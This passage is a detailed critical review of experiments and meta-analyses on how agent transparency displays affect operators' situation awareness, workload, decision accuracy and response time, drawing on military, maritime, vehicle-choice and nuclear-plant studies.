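Bhaskara presented five studies as the only ones to date that had varied the level of transparency and measured its effects. They were the two IMPACT experiments and the studies of the squad member, RoboLeader and the earlier route-planning task. All five came from the Army programme behind the SAT model, so they could not show whether the findings held elsewhere. The set also omitted two drone studies from 2014 and 2015, by another group, which van de Merwe and colleagues found in a later search. Both reported gains in awareness.

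Bhaskara reported a measure of situation awareness for only one of the five, the squad-member experiment, which used freeze probes. The RoboLeader participants also answered awareness queries, but Bhaskara worked from 2016 publications, and the full Army report appeared in 2017. Giving a reason did not significantly raise awareness in either of that report's experiments. Including them would have made the count one experiment with a gain and two without.

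The evidence that too much transparency can do harm is also weaker than it seems. Part of it comes from the squad member's display with uncertainty information, which, as noted earlier, did not do significantly worse than the version without it.

In the route-planning study, total resource use did not differ between the displays in either experiment. In the second experiment, a robot joined the squad, and participants also had to save its fuel and battery. Battery use did not differ between displays, but fuel use was highest with the simplest display, lowest when the display added reasons, and in between when it also added a forecast. This only partly supports the claim that "more information made the choices worse", so the RoboLeader time stamp remains the main evidence that adding information can hurt.

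Bhaskara sorted the displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. The medium displays all added the agent's reasoning, but the high ones added different things: uncertainty in the 2016 IMPACT experiment, projected outcomes in the squad-member work and the age of a report in RoboLeader. If one "high" display helps and another does not, the cause may be the kind of information rather than the amount.

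In 2020 Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published a journal review, also of five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, they found emerging evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately, possible evidence that it raises awareness, and a possible increase in workload, indicated by a change in pupil size in one study. The same year, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson reviewed five experiments, only two of which were in Bhaskara's set, against four models of transparency. They judged the attempts to validate the models incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had put different information at the same SAT level.

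### Seventeen studies, sorted by the operator's job

Van de Merwe and colleagues ran the first systematic search. They looked in Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for peer-reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published in English between January 2000 and January 2021. The search returned 1,714 articles, or 1,575 without duplicates. They read 59 in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks, and eight used the SAT model.

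The reviewers grouped the studies by what the operator had to do. The table follows their account of the results.

| Operator's job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in 1: higher on freeze probes, unchanged on self-ratings | Unchanged | Slower in 1, faster in 2, unchanged in 1 |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Measured in 4: higher in 2, mixed in 1, unchanged in 1 | Lower in 3, higher in 1 | Faster in 2 |
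| Only watch the agent | 6 | Measured in 4: higher in 1, unchanged in 3 | Higher in 1, lower in 1, otherwise unchanged | Unchanged in the 1 that measured it |

Nine of the 17 studies measured awareness, using SAGAT freeze probes, SART self-ratings, ratings of confidence in one's own awareness, or a test of how well operators could follow the process they were running. Three of the nine reported clear gains, two had mixed results and four found no effect. None found that awareness fell. Two of the three studies that reported gains are the drone studies of 2014 and 2015, which have the same authors and the same idea of showing what the drone can do and where it is heading. The third is the squad-member experiment.

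The evidence on decisions is more consistent. Among the studies in which people judged proposals, three found that transparency raised both proper use and correct rejection, one found no effect, and none found a decline. In another study, airline pilots checked an automated planner's choice of diversion airport less often when the planner was more transparent. The screen may already have shown them what they needed to know, or they may have become complacent, and the number of checks can't show which.

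In their abstract, van de Merwe and colleagues report that transparency has a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, for people who judge proposals and people who supervise. The awareness claim goes too far for people who judge proposals. Only one of the six proposal studies measured awareness, and later in the paper they say there is too little data for a conclusion. Most of the awareness evidence comes from studies of supervising and watching, and the results were mostly null when people only watched.

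Their rules also excluded technical reports. This is a sensible way to maintain quality, but it left out the full RoboLeader report and its null results on situation awareness.

### What a count of results can show

These reviews mostly use vote counting, in which the reviewer records whether an outcome rose, fell or showed no effect in each study, then looks for the most common result. Van de Merwe and colleagues had to use this method because some studies reported full statistics and others almost none.

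"No effect" usually means "no significant effect", and small experiments often miss real effects. If a display raises awareness by 0.4 standard deviations and nine teams each test it with 20 people per group, each team has only about a 23% chance of a significant result. On average, two of the nine will find one. A reviewer who only counts significant and non-significant results would report that most studies found no effect. Adding more studies of the same size wouldn't help, since about three-quarters would still find no significant effect.

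Averaging the same nine experiments gives a better answer. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.32, and the average has a third of that, about 0.11. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.6, which excludes zero.

Five of the nine studies reported at least one gain in awareness, so the four null results do not show that transparency has no effect. If it had none, and each study had a 10% chance of a spurious gain because it compared several displays or awareness levels, five or more of the nine would report a gain about once in a thousand tries. With a 20% chance per study, the probability would be about 2%. This rough calculation treats the studies as independent, which the two drone papers are not, and assumes that null results are as likely to be published as gains. The calculation also can't be used to interpret the gains, some of which, in the squad-member experiment,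 came from reading a forecast off the screen.

### Pooling 81 studies, and pooling ten

In 2023 Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, a statistical average of results across studies, which covered 81 studies according to Rajabiyazdi. According to a later summary by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*, introducing or increasing transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of the human and the automation working together, and a medium one on the speed of their interaction. By the usual conventions, these are improvements of around 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. Transparency also significantly raised operators' awareness and their dependence on the automation. The analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures.

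This is the most favourable of the syntheses, but the rise in dependence needs careful interpretation, because team accuracy can rise when people defer to an aid more, even if they judge it no better. If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts 80% of its right proposals and rejects 60% of its wrong ones is correct in 78% of cases. An operator who accepts 95% of all its proposals is correct in 86%, but rejects only 5% of the wrong ones. Because the synthesis included automation failures, greater deference is less likely to explain the whole result. Separate figures for proper use and correct rejection would settle the question.

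*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), part of Rajabiyazdi's doctoral work at the University of Toronto, reached a much less favorable conclusion. It describes 46 experiments, found among 660 articles on transparency and 629 more from their reference lists. To qualify, an experiment had to assign conditions at random, involve some uncertainty and vulnerability, and compare a display that disclosed information about the automation with one that did not. Thirty-eight of the experiments measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 awareness.

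Rajabiyazdi first calculated Cohen's d for each study, mostly from the F statistic reported with an analysis of variance. With two separate groups, d = √(F × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), so an F of 4 with 20 people per group gives a d of 0.63. F has no sign, so the analyst has to check the group averages to see which display did better. The next step is a weighted average, in which each study's weight is 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the variance of that study's estimate and τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies. The final step uses the weighted average and τ² to predict the effect in a new system.

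The pooled comparison contains ten studies. According to Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, the result does not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. The abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, states more broadly that there is little evidence that transparency is a generalizable principle, and that different versions of it have led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

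Failing to show an average gain does not show that there is none, especially with ten studies. The point about generality is stronger, because it concerns the spread of effects as well as their average. If ten experiments with 20 people per group had an average effect of 0.4 and a τ of 0.4, the interval for the average would run from about 0.1 to 0.7, so transparency would help on average. But the interval for the next system's true effect would run from about −0.6 to 1.4, so a designer who added reasons to a new display might get a large improvement or a moderate loss.

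Rajabiyazdi also notes that many studies reported their data incompletely or in a form unsuited to pooling. The analysis did not yet include checks for study quality or publication bias, and it had not pooled the results on awareness, workload or trust. Its conclusion therefore covers only task performance, and it gives no average effect on awareness from the 12 experiments that measured it.

### Why the syntheses disagree

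One explanation is that they averaged different things under the name "transparency". Sargent and colleagues counted several forms, including the raw data behind the advice, the automation's confidence in its own judgment, and instructions on how its algorithm works. Rajabiyazdi separated displays that add one type of information from those that add two or more, and compared each with the same display without the addition. The ten pooled studies belong to the one-type comparison, which tests each type of information more cleanly but understates the benefit of displays whose parts work together, as projections and uncertainty may have done in the IMPACT follow-up.

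Even the meanings of the labels vary. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes Bhaskara and colleagues' "high" level as an estimate of the automation's confidence, but in 2017 the same label also covered projected outcomes and a time stamp. Rajabiyazdi's slides summarize the situation under the heading "Transparency is a mess".

These distinctions affect results. Pharmer and colleagues gave students an aid that advised them how to steer a simulated ship away from a collision, and its advice was right on 28 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. In one experiment, 72 students learned in advance which factors the aid used, including the rules of the road at sea. They followed its advice more and steered more safely than students in an earlier experiment, whose aid did not use those rules. The gain may not be due to the explanation alone, because the comparison is between separate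 experiments and the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions. In another experiment, the aid showed its confidence to half the students, with no benefit. A meta-analysis that counted both the explanation and the confidence display as transparency would average a gain with a null result, and the average would not describe either one accurately.

The syntheses also combine outcomes differently. Sargent and colleagues reported accuracy and speed separately, while Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped response accuracy, response time, event detection, goal achievement and self-ratings under operator performance, but discussed them one by one. When a display helps one measure and hurts another, pooling can hide a trade-off that designers need to know about. For example, if a display improves decisions by half a standard deviation and slows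 them by the same amount, the average effect is zero. In the IMPACT follow-up, operators made better choices but took longer to make them.

The studies also differ in their participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which used students or members of the public. They counted four as using subject-matter experts, but two of these recruited car drivers, one recruited licensed nuclear operators and one recruited airline pilots. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Students new to an agent know little about it beyond what the display shows, so a fuller display can add a lot. Trained operators may already know most of what it adds, or may be the only people able to use it. The direction in which the choice of participants biases the results will be unknown until someone tests both groups with the same displays.

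Rajabiyazdi tried to explain the variation by sorting the ten studies by number of tasks and level of skill. Six had participants do several tasks at once, two had them do two tasks, and two had them do one. Eight required intermediate skill, one required more, and one required less. Groups of one or two studies are too small to show where transparency helps.

The syntheses draw on some of the same experiments, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Bhaskara's 2017 review and van de Merwe and colleagues' review both include the 2016 IMPACT study and the squad-member work. Two reviews that both report better decisions with transparency may be reporting results from the same 60 or so students.

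### What they say about workload

Most of the reviews found no general increase in workload. Three studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review measured workload with NASA-TLX, and none found a significant difference between displays. The change in pupil size mentioned in the 2020 review is weak evidence of higher workload, since pupils also respond to screen brightness.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found two studies in which workload rose. In the squad-member experiment, people looked at the display for longer at a time as it showed more information, although their workload ratings did not change. In the other, people supervised a robot in a maze, and their NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because they rated the task as more physically demanding. The researchers who ran the maze study suggest that participants experienced the extra reading as physical effort. This odd result shows why the six NASA-TLX scales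 need to be reported separately.

Workload fell in the two drone studies, in two of three experiments with nuclear operators, and in a study where an automated wingman told participants that it intended to support them. The nuclear experiments suggest that where the information appears matters. Operators reported less workload when it appeared beside the relevant equipment, but no change when it appeared on separate displays about a plant-wide agent. They also noticed fewer process deviations with the separate displays.

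These are still mostly counts of non-significant differences. The intervals behind such results can be wide, as the squad-member and RoboLeader data show, and a pooled estimate would narrow them. Rajabiyazdi had 24 experiments that measured workload but had not yet combined them. Researchers who cite Sargent and colleagues alongside the narrative reviews usually conclude that transparency can improve decisions without adding to perceived workload. The reviews do show that a workload increase is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is always small.

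### What they say about response time

The syntheses contradict each other more plainly on response time. Bhaskara concluded in 2017, from three studies, that transparency did not seem to affect it. One of the three did find a delay. In the second route-planning experiment, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display added reasons, but adding the forecast caused no further delay. The IMPACT follow-up, in which participants decided more slowly with the fullest display, had not yet been published in full.

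Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a moderately positive relationship between transparency and response speed. This holds for supervisors, who were quicker to steer drones away from hazards and to deal with faults in a nuclear plant. The four studies that timed people judging proposals gave three different results, as the table shows. Sargent and colleagues report an even more favourable result, a medium benefit to speed.

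The kind of response the operator has to make probably explains part of this. An operator who must react to a hazard saves time if the display already shows what the drone is about to do. An operator who must decide whether a plan is sound has more to check when the display gives reasons for it. An average across both tasks depends on how many studies of each the analyst included, and the designer of a planning agent can't use it to estimate how many seconds the reasons will add.

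### Syntheses since 2023

The newer meta-analyses are mostly on related questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pools 87 studies of factors associated with situation awareness, including task performance. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation reduced workload (an effect of about 0.5, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.75) and modestly improved a combined measure of safety (0.3, interval 0.05 to 0.55).

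Johnson rated each system's transparency as low, moderate or high, based on whether the interface showed its current mode and its reasons, and reports that the more transparent systems led to better-calibrated trust. The systems also differed in their tasks and in what made them switch modes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of transparency. The safety measure combines awareness scores with detection of critical events and recovery from failures, so it can't be used to estimate awareness either.

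Pooling results from a single laboratory avoids some of these problems, since the task and the displays stay much the same. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments in which people could choose how much information to see, along with an analysis that combines results from the same research group. Being able to choose did not make people's use of the automation more accurate than a fixed display did. When the fixed displays were compared, the advantage of high over low transparency in the second experiment was close to what the group had found before, but it did not appear in the first, although the researchers were testing the same idea.

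## 2017 to 2025: decision aids, time pressure and the cost in seconds

A series of mainly Australian experiments estimates more directly than the meta-analyses how many seconds an explanation adds to a decision. Participants made dozens or hundreds of short, separate decisions about an aid's advice, and the researchers timed them. None of the experiments measured situation awareness, so they do not show what participants knew. They did measure how a fuller display affected decision time and workload ratings, and these two measures often disagree.

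### Identifying ships at sea

Chan's master's thesis, *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (2017), tested the SAT displays in surveillance rather than route planning. Twenty-seven civilian staff of Australia's defence science agency watched a simulated ship's radar and labelled each contact friendly, neutral or suspect. Few had any experience of this work. An agent recommended labels using an unmanned aircraft's sensors. In each session it recommended the wrong label for 6 of the 20 scored contacts, because it lacked data from the ship's own radar and from the contacts' identification signals, which the participants had on their screens.

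Each participant used three displays, in an order that varied between participants. The Level 1 display used coloured marks to show whether the contact's appearance, movement and electronic signals looked threatening. The Levels 1+2 display added a line of text giving the reason for each mark, and the Levels 1+2+3 display added text about what the agent expected. No display showed uncertainty, and participants had no deadline, although Chan asked them to be quick as well as accurate.

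| Measure | Level 1 | Levels 1+2 | Levels 1+2+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Time to accept right advice | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |
| Trust in the agent's analysis (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Trust in the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Each addition to the display led people to accept more of the right recommendations, but the rate at which they rejected wrong ones did not change significantly. Weighting the two rates by the 14 right and 6 wrong recommendations gives 84% good decisions with Level 1, 88% with Levels 1+2 and 93% with the fullest display. In the 2016 IMPACT experiment, by contrast, the fuller displays had helped most with wrong plans. Chan suggests that people may want a stronger argument before they overrule an agent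 that has given its reasons. The lack of uncertainty information may also explain the difference, since the third IMPACT display included it.

Participants took about 7.4 seconds longer to reject wrong advice with either fuller display than with Level 1, an increase of nearly 30%. A delay would be expected there, because the added text gave reasons for the wrong label and participants had to check them against the radar. Accepting correct advice did not take significantly longer. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ between displays. Among the separate scales, only participants' ratings of their own performance changed, and they were right that they had done better.

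Trust in the agent's analysis rose significantly with the fullest display, but trust in its decisions did not. People trusted the analysis more than the decisions throughout. This is consistent with the agent's accuracy, since it analysed its data correctly every time but was right about only 70% of contacts.

### Choosing a vehicle from graphs instead of text

Researchers at the University of Western Australia used a task with more arithmetic and less reading. On each mission, the participant picks one of two unmanned vehicles. Each vehicle is scored on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the importance of each score varies by mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route change its scores. An aid called the Recommender labels the vehicle it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. Its wrong recommendations come from missing a hazard or misestimating its effect.

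Suppose Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes, a thunderstorm on its route adds 14, and Vehicle 2 needs 30. With the low-transparency display, the participant has to find the storm on the map, add 14 to 20 and compare 34 with 30. The high-transparency display adds a bar graph with the storm symbol, the 14 minutes and the total. If the Recommender overlooked the storm, the bar shows 20 minutes and no storm symbol, so a participant who compares the graph with the map can see the mistake. Chan's agent, by contrast, gave accurate reasons that left something out.

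In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people each completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each. They used either a medium-transparency display, which showed only the final scores, or a high-transparency display, which also showed the hazards and their effects. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the high-transparency display and 18.0 seconds with the medium one. Weighted NASA-TLX workload scores were 53.0 and 57.6, respectively.

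Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and accepting a right plan counted as correct only if that judgement was correct too. When the plan was right, they did both on 94% of missions with the high-transparency display and 88% with the medium one. This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing what people understood, but it covers only the aid's figures, not the wider situation.

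Half the participants used an aid that was 65% reliable and half used one that was 90% reliable. Participants trusted the more reliable aid more (3.1 against 2.3 on a five-point scale), regardless of the display. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the high-transparency display. Among people who had that display, those with the more reliable aid rejected 65% of wrong advice and those with the less reliable aid rejected 76%. This suggests that people checked the more reliable aid less, even when the graph made checking easy.

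The 2024 paper *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a test with 131 students, who each did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. They had 25 seconds per mission, and the aid was correct 75% of the time. With high transparency they accepted 91% of correct advice instead of 86%, but they rejected wrong advice about equally often (73% and 72%), so correct decisions rose from about 82% to 86%. With high transparency, correct decisions also took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, workload fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point rating, and trust rose from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5.

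About half of these students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning it was right 90% or 60% of the time. The students clearly used these labels, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so there was no overall benefit. When the aid was highly confident, they decided 1.7 seconds faster and reported less workload, but rejected only 64% of wrong advice, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident.

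*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment that used feedback to encourage people to check an aid's advice more carefully. Every participant used low and high transparency, and one group also received feedback. When someone's trust in the aid was poorly calibrated, a message told them to take their time and check the display. The messages did not make their use of the aid more accurate. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, decision time, rated workload and trust, and feedback did not strengthen these effects.

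### Experiments where accuracy did not improve

An experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, published in 2021, used the same kind of task and found the opposite of the 2016 IMPACT result. People managed multiple unmanned vehicles with an aid at different levels of transparency. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency made them readier to agree with the aid, lowered their rate of correct rejection and left them less able to tell right advice from wrong. A detailed display could produce this pattern by making advice look well founded, so that people stop checking it.

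In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how much people checked an aid's advice. Participants used an imperfect aid to choose vehicles and could pay to verify its advice with a calculator. Mistakes cost more on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones. On high-risk missions, people used the calculator more, rejected more wrong advice and reported higher workload. Those with the more transparent aid used the calculator less, and high risk did not slow their decisions as it did for the others. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload ratings were about the same.

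The two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* suggest that people have to learn how to save time with the fuller display. In the second, decisions were slightly faster with high than with low transparency (d = 0.27). There was no difference in the first 50 missions, but there was a medium one in the last 50 (d = 0.66). The first experiment found no gain in decision time, perhaps because mixing the two displays from mission to mission stopped people from settling into a routine.

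When participants could choose, they asked for the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, they chose it for missions they had rated as harder beforehand (5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the rest). It took no extra time to load and did not clutter the screen, so they presumably saw reading it as work.

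The paper also pools six of the group's vehicle experiments. On average, the fuller display led people to accept right advice more often, make correct decisions faster, rate their workload lower and trust the aid more. It did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice. All four earlier experiments in the pool showed better discrimination between right and wrong advice, so the 2021 result in which discrimination got worse cannot be among them. The pooled figures are therefore a good guide to this version of the task, but less so to decision aids in general.

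### Deadlines and a second task

Operators who work at their own pace can deal with a fuller screen by taking longer. If that is how they avoid feeling a higher workload, a tight deadline should lead to worse decisions or higher workload ratings.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. In the 2024 experiment with the longer limit, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit probably cut many of them short. Under the shorter limit, people used the aid less accurately and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure or change rated workload.

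People gained from the fuller graphs even when they had to hurry, which would be surprising if reading them took many extra seconds. The benefit was no larger under time pressure, though, and a display that spares people arithmetic ought to help most when they have least time for it. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. Perhaps people in a hurry look only at the totals and skip the comparison with the map.

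In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft added a second task that the aid did not help with. Higher transparency still made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Most of the gain again came from accepting right advice, and people again leaned towards agreeing with the aid. Higher transparency did not change decision time, rated workload or trust, and it did not offset the harm that the second task did to accuracy.

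The time saving disappeared in this experiment, so operators with other duties may not save the one or two seconds found when people did one task at a time. But the experiment gives no sign that a fuller display slows these operators down.

### Why seconds and ratings come apart

The table shows what changed when the display became more transparent. Rated workload never rose, whichever way the decision time went.

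| Experiment | Use of the advice | Decision time | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Better on right advice only | Longer when rejecting wrong advice | No change |
| Loft and colleagues | No change | Extra time on high-risk missions disappeared | No change |
| *Transparent Automated Advice* | Better on right advice only | 4.5 s shorter | Lower |
| Second-task experiment (2023) | Better, mainly on right advice | No change | No change |
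| Tatasciore and Loft | Better, mainly on right advice | Limited to 25 or 12 s | No change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Better on right advice only | 1.0 s shorter | Lower |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | Better | Shorter | Lower |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, second experiment | Better on right advice only | Shorter | No significant change |

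One explanation is that the fuller display saves people more effort in checking the raw data than it adds in reading. Loft and colleagues provide the most direct support, because they recorded people checking less. The experiments in which both time and ratings fell also fit this explanation. The graphs in those experiments replaced several small calculations, while Chan's text did not replace any.

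Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. It also made decisions faster and lowered rated workload, apparently with or without a recommendation. This suggests that the time saving did not come only from agreeing with the aid sooner, since it would then have depended on the recommendation too.

Operators can save effort and still check less well. In the 2024 paper, decisions got faster and the rate of correct rejection held steady, so people caught neither more nor fewer errors, even though the graph displayed them. Gegoff and colleagues also found that recommendations made people worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate. In Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 study, correct rejection fell, which looks more like deference than efficiency.

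The second explanation is that operators pace themselves. None of the NASA-TLX scales measures how long a task took, so someone who spends 33 seconds on a contact instead of 26, at the same steady pace, could truthfully give the same ratings. The slower responses in the IMPACT follow-up, where workload did not change, fit this explanation, and Chan's seem to fit it at first sight.

In Chan's data, people using the Level 1 display wrongly rejected good advice on 16% of the contacts where the agent was right, taking 53 seconds on average to do it. With the fullest display they did so on only 2%. Chan's response times, weighted by how often each kind of response happened, average about 29.6 seconds per contact with Level 1 and 29.2 with either fuller display. This estimate is rough because some of the times come from very few contacts. It suggests that the fuller displays did not lengthen the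 work, but moved time from doubting good advice to examining bad advice, where operators ought to spend it. That is consistent with the flat workload ratings.

This also shows a weakness in how most of the vehicle experiments report decision time. They average it over correct decisions only, so a display that turns a long, wrong decision into a fairly long, correct one can increase the average.

A third possibility is that the workload ratings were insensitive. Chan raises this too, suggesting that eye movements or pupil size might have reflected the longer rejections. In *Transparent Automated Advice*, the difference in decision time was large (d of about 0.8) and the difference in NASA-TLX was small (about 0.3), though both went the same way. A rating at the end of a long session seems to capture only part of the effect seen in decision times. Ratings after each mission may be more sensitive.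 In the 2024 paper, which used them, a change of 1.7 seconds between the two confidence levels came with a clearly significant change of 0.3 points in workload.

In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues propose using the capacity coefficient, a measure of how efficiently a person processes information, to examine how added transparency affects workload without relying on ratings. They demonstrate the method on data from one participant, so it is a proposal for future experiments and not yet evidence about any display.

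An unchanged average workload rating can also hide differences between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants chose vehicles with the help of an aid that had no, medium or high transparency. Those who were better at controlling their attention used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent, and those who were worse at it gained nothing. If more transparency also reduced effort for the first group and increased it for the second, the average rating would hardly change. This is a guess, since the reported result concerns accuracy.

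The remaining explanation is that the experiments were too small. Chan chose a sample of 27 people to detect effects like those in the 2016 IMPACT experiment. The change in workload in the 2024 paper was smaller, about 0.28 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. Chan's design had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a change of that size in either direction, and needed about 100 people for an 80% chance. The flat ratings in the ship task are therefore weak evidence against a small rise in workload. The vehicle experiments are stronger evidence, because their samples were several times larger and any changes in their ratings were decreases.

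## 2021 to 2026: tests with trained operators

The Australian experiments timed people's decisions but did not test their situation awareness, and most participants were new to the work. Ship's officers and reactor operators have years of practice, follow written procedures and usually have several other things to watch, so a fuller display may affect them differently. Researchers have also tested transparency displays with reactor crews, navigators and Army pilots, and the maritime and Army experiments measured awareness.

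### Reactor crews and two meanings of transparency

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019; in print 2021) describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual components, such as interlocks, controllers and protection systems. For example, if an interlock holds a pump off while a valve is closed, an ordinary display shows an operator only that the pump won't start. A transparent display could show next to the pump that the interlock is active. Both experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improves crews' performance.

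In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures by itself, and separate displays showed what this agent was doing. The benefits did not reappear, and according to van de Merwe's systematic review, crews noticed fewer process deviations. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to agents.

This is a reason for caution about the Army research, because an agent that carries out procedures is closer to RoboLeader or the IMPACT planner than an interlock is. But the experiments differed in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. Crews may have gained nothing because an agent is harder to explain than an interlock, or because a separate display drew their attention away from the plant. Putting the agent's information beside the equipment it controls would help separate these explanations.

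The first two experiments also show that experts can benefit from transparency. Licensed operators already know what an interlock does, but they can't know from training whether it is acting now. Showing the automation's current state may therefore be useful at any level of experience, while general reasons that experts already know may be less useful.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human factors, it means that operators can see into automation and observe its goals, activities, inner workings and effects. In fields such as remote control and computer networks, it means that the technology works so smoothly that people don't notice it. The SAT model uses the first sense, which Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling "apparency", a term from 1978, to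 avoid confusion.

Automation is sometimes better designed to work without showing operators what it is doing. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without telling the driver, and a panel explaining each correction would only distract. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, software that pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The flight manual did not mention MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed pilots when it was active. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots tried to counter it without being able to understand what it was doing.

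Skraaning and colleagues suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if, among other changes, it had compared several sensors, and they do not treat the crashes as proof that automation should always be transparent. They warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. They also mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency distracted operators from their main tasks. This is probably one of the three experiments described above, because they cite their own 2019 work for it.

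The crashes can't show how much a display would have helped, because nobody compared crews with and without one. But the crashes do suggest that knowing what the automation is doing can justify some extra reading only if the operator may have to step in. The Army experiments mostly rest on the assumption that the operator needs to understand the agent.

Skraaning and colleagues also propose a compromise for machine-learning systems, whose workings may be too complex for anyone to follow. Operators would see a simplified rationale, enough to justify relying on the system's decisions. This would make awareness harder to measure. An experimenter can mark an answer to "Why did the agent choose this route?" as right or wrong only if somebody knows the real reason, and an operator who had learned the simplified reason perfectly could still be wrong about the real one.

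They found little evidence about the SAT model's effect on situation awareness, and the significant effects were weak. Besides the squad-member gains, they cite an experiment in which transparency had no effect on the awareness of people supervising a robot as it followed a path. They also want experiments to include a baseline with no transparency information, which many comparisons of SAT levels lack.

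### Navigators reading a collision-avoidance agent

If ships sail themselves, navigators may supervise them from land and take over when necessary. They would then have to judge whether a ship's agent has interpreted the surrounding traffic correctly. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how researchers decided what such an agent should show. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information navigators use under the international collision regulations, then developed interface designs in workshops with 5 navigators. The resulting designs are based more closely on operators' actual work than the displays in the student experiments were.

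In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four transparency levels, which varied how much the system showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

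Suppose a ferry is crossing from the right, or starboard, side. The system might show only that it plans to turn to starboard. A fuller display could add that the ship is giving way because the ferry is on its starboard side, and a still fuller one could add the distances and speeds behind that judgement. A navigator who sees only the planned turn has to work out which vessel caused it, which is easy with one ferry in sight but much harder with six vessels nearby.

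Transparency improved the navigators' awareness without raising their mental workload, but they took longer to comprehend the agent's decisions and plans when it showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at every transparency level, except that transparency cancelled its effect on Level 2 awareness (comprehension). Navigators therefore understood the agent's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

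This is the clearest support for the SAT model from people who do the job, because under the model, adding reasons should mainly improve comprehension. But, as in the squad-member experiment, part of the gain must come from navigators reading the answer off the screen. The effect of complexity is more informative, because working out the agent's reasons from the traffic gets harder as more ships appear, while reading them gets harder much more slowly. The display therefore seems to have saved navigators some thinking in heavy traffic, when they most needed the help.

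Operators took longer but did not rate their workload higher, which matches the IMPACT follow-up and fits the idea that people pace themselves. The delay would often be harmless at sea. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close the gap by about 150 metres in ten seconds, which matters little if they are still several kilometres apart. The delay could matter in a narrow channel, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with time-critical uses.

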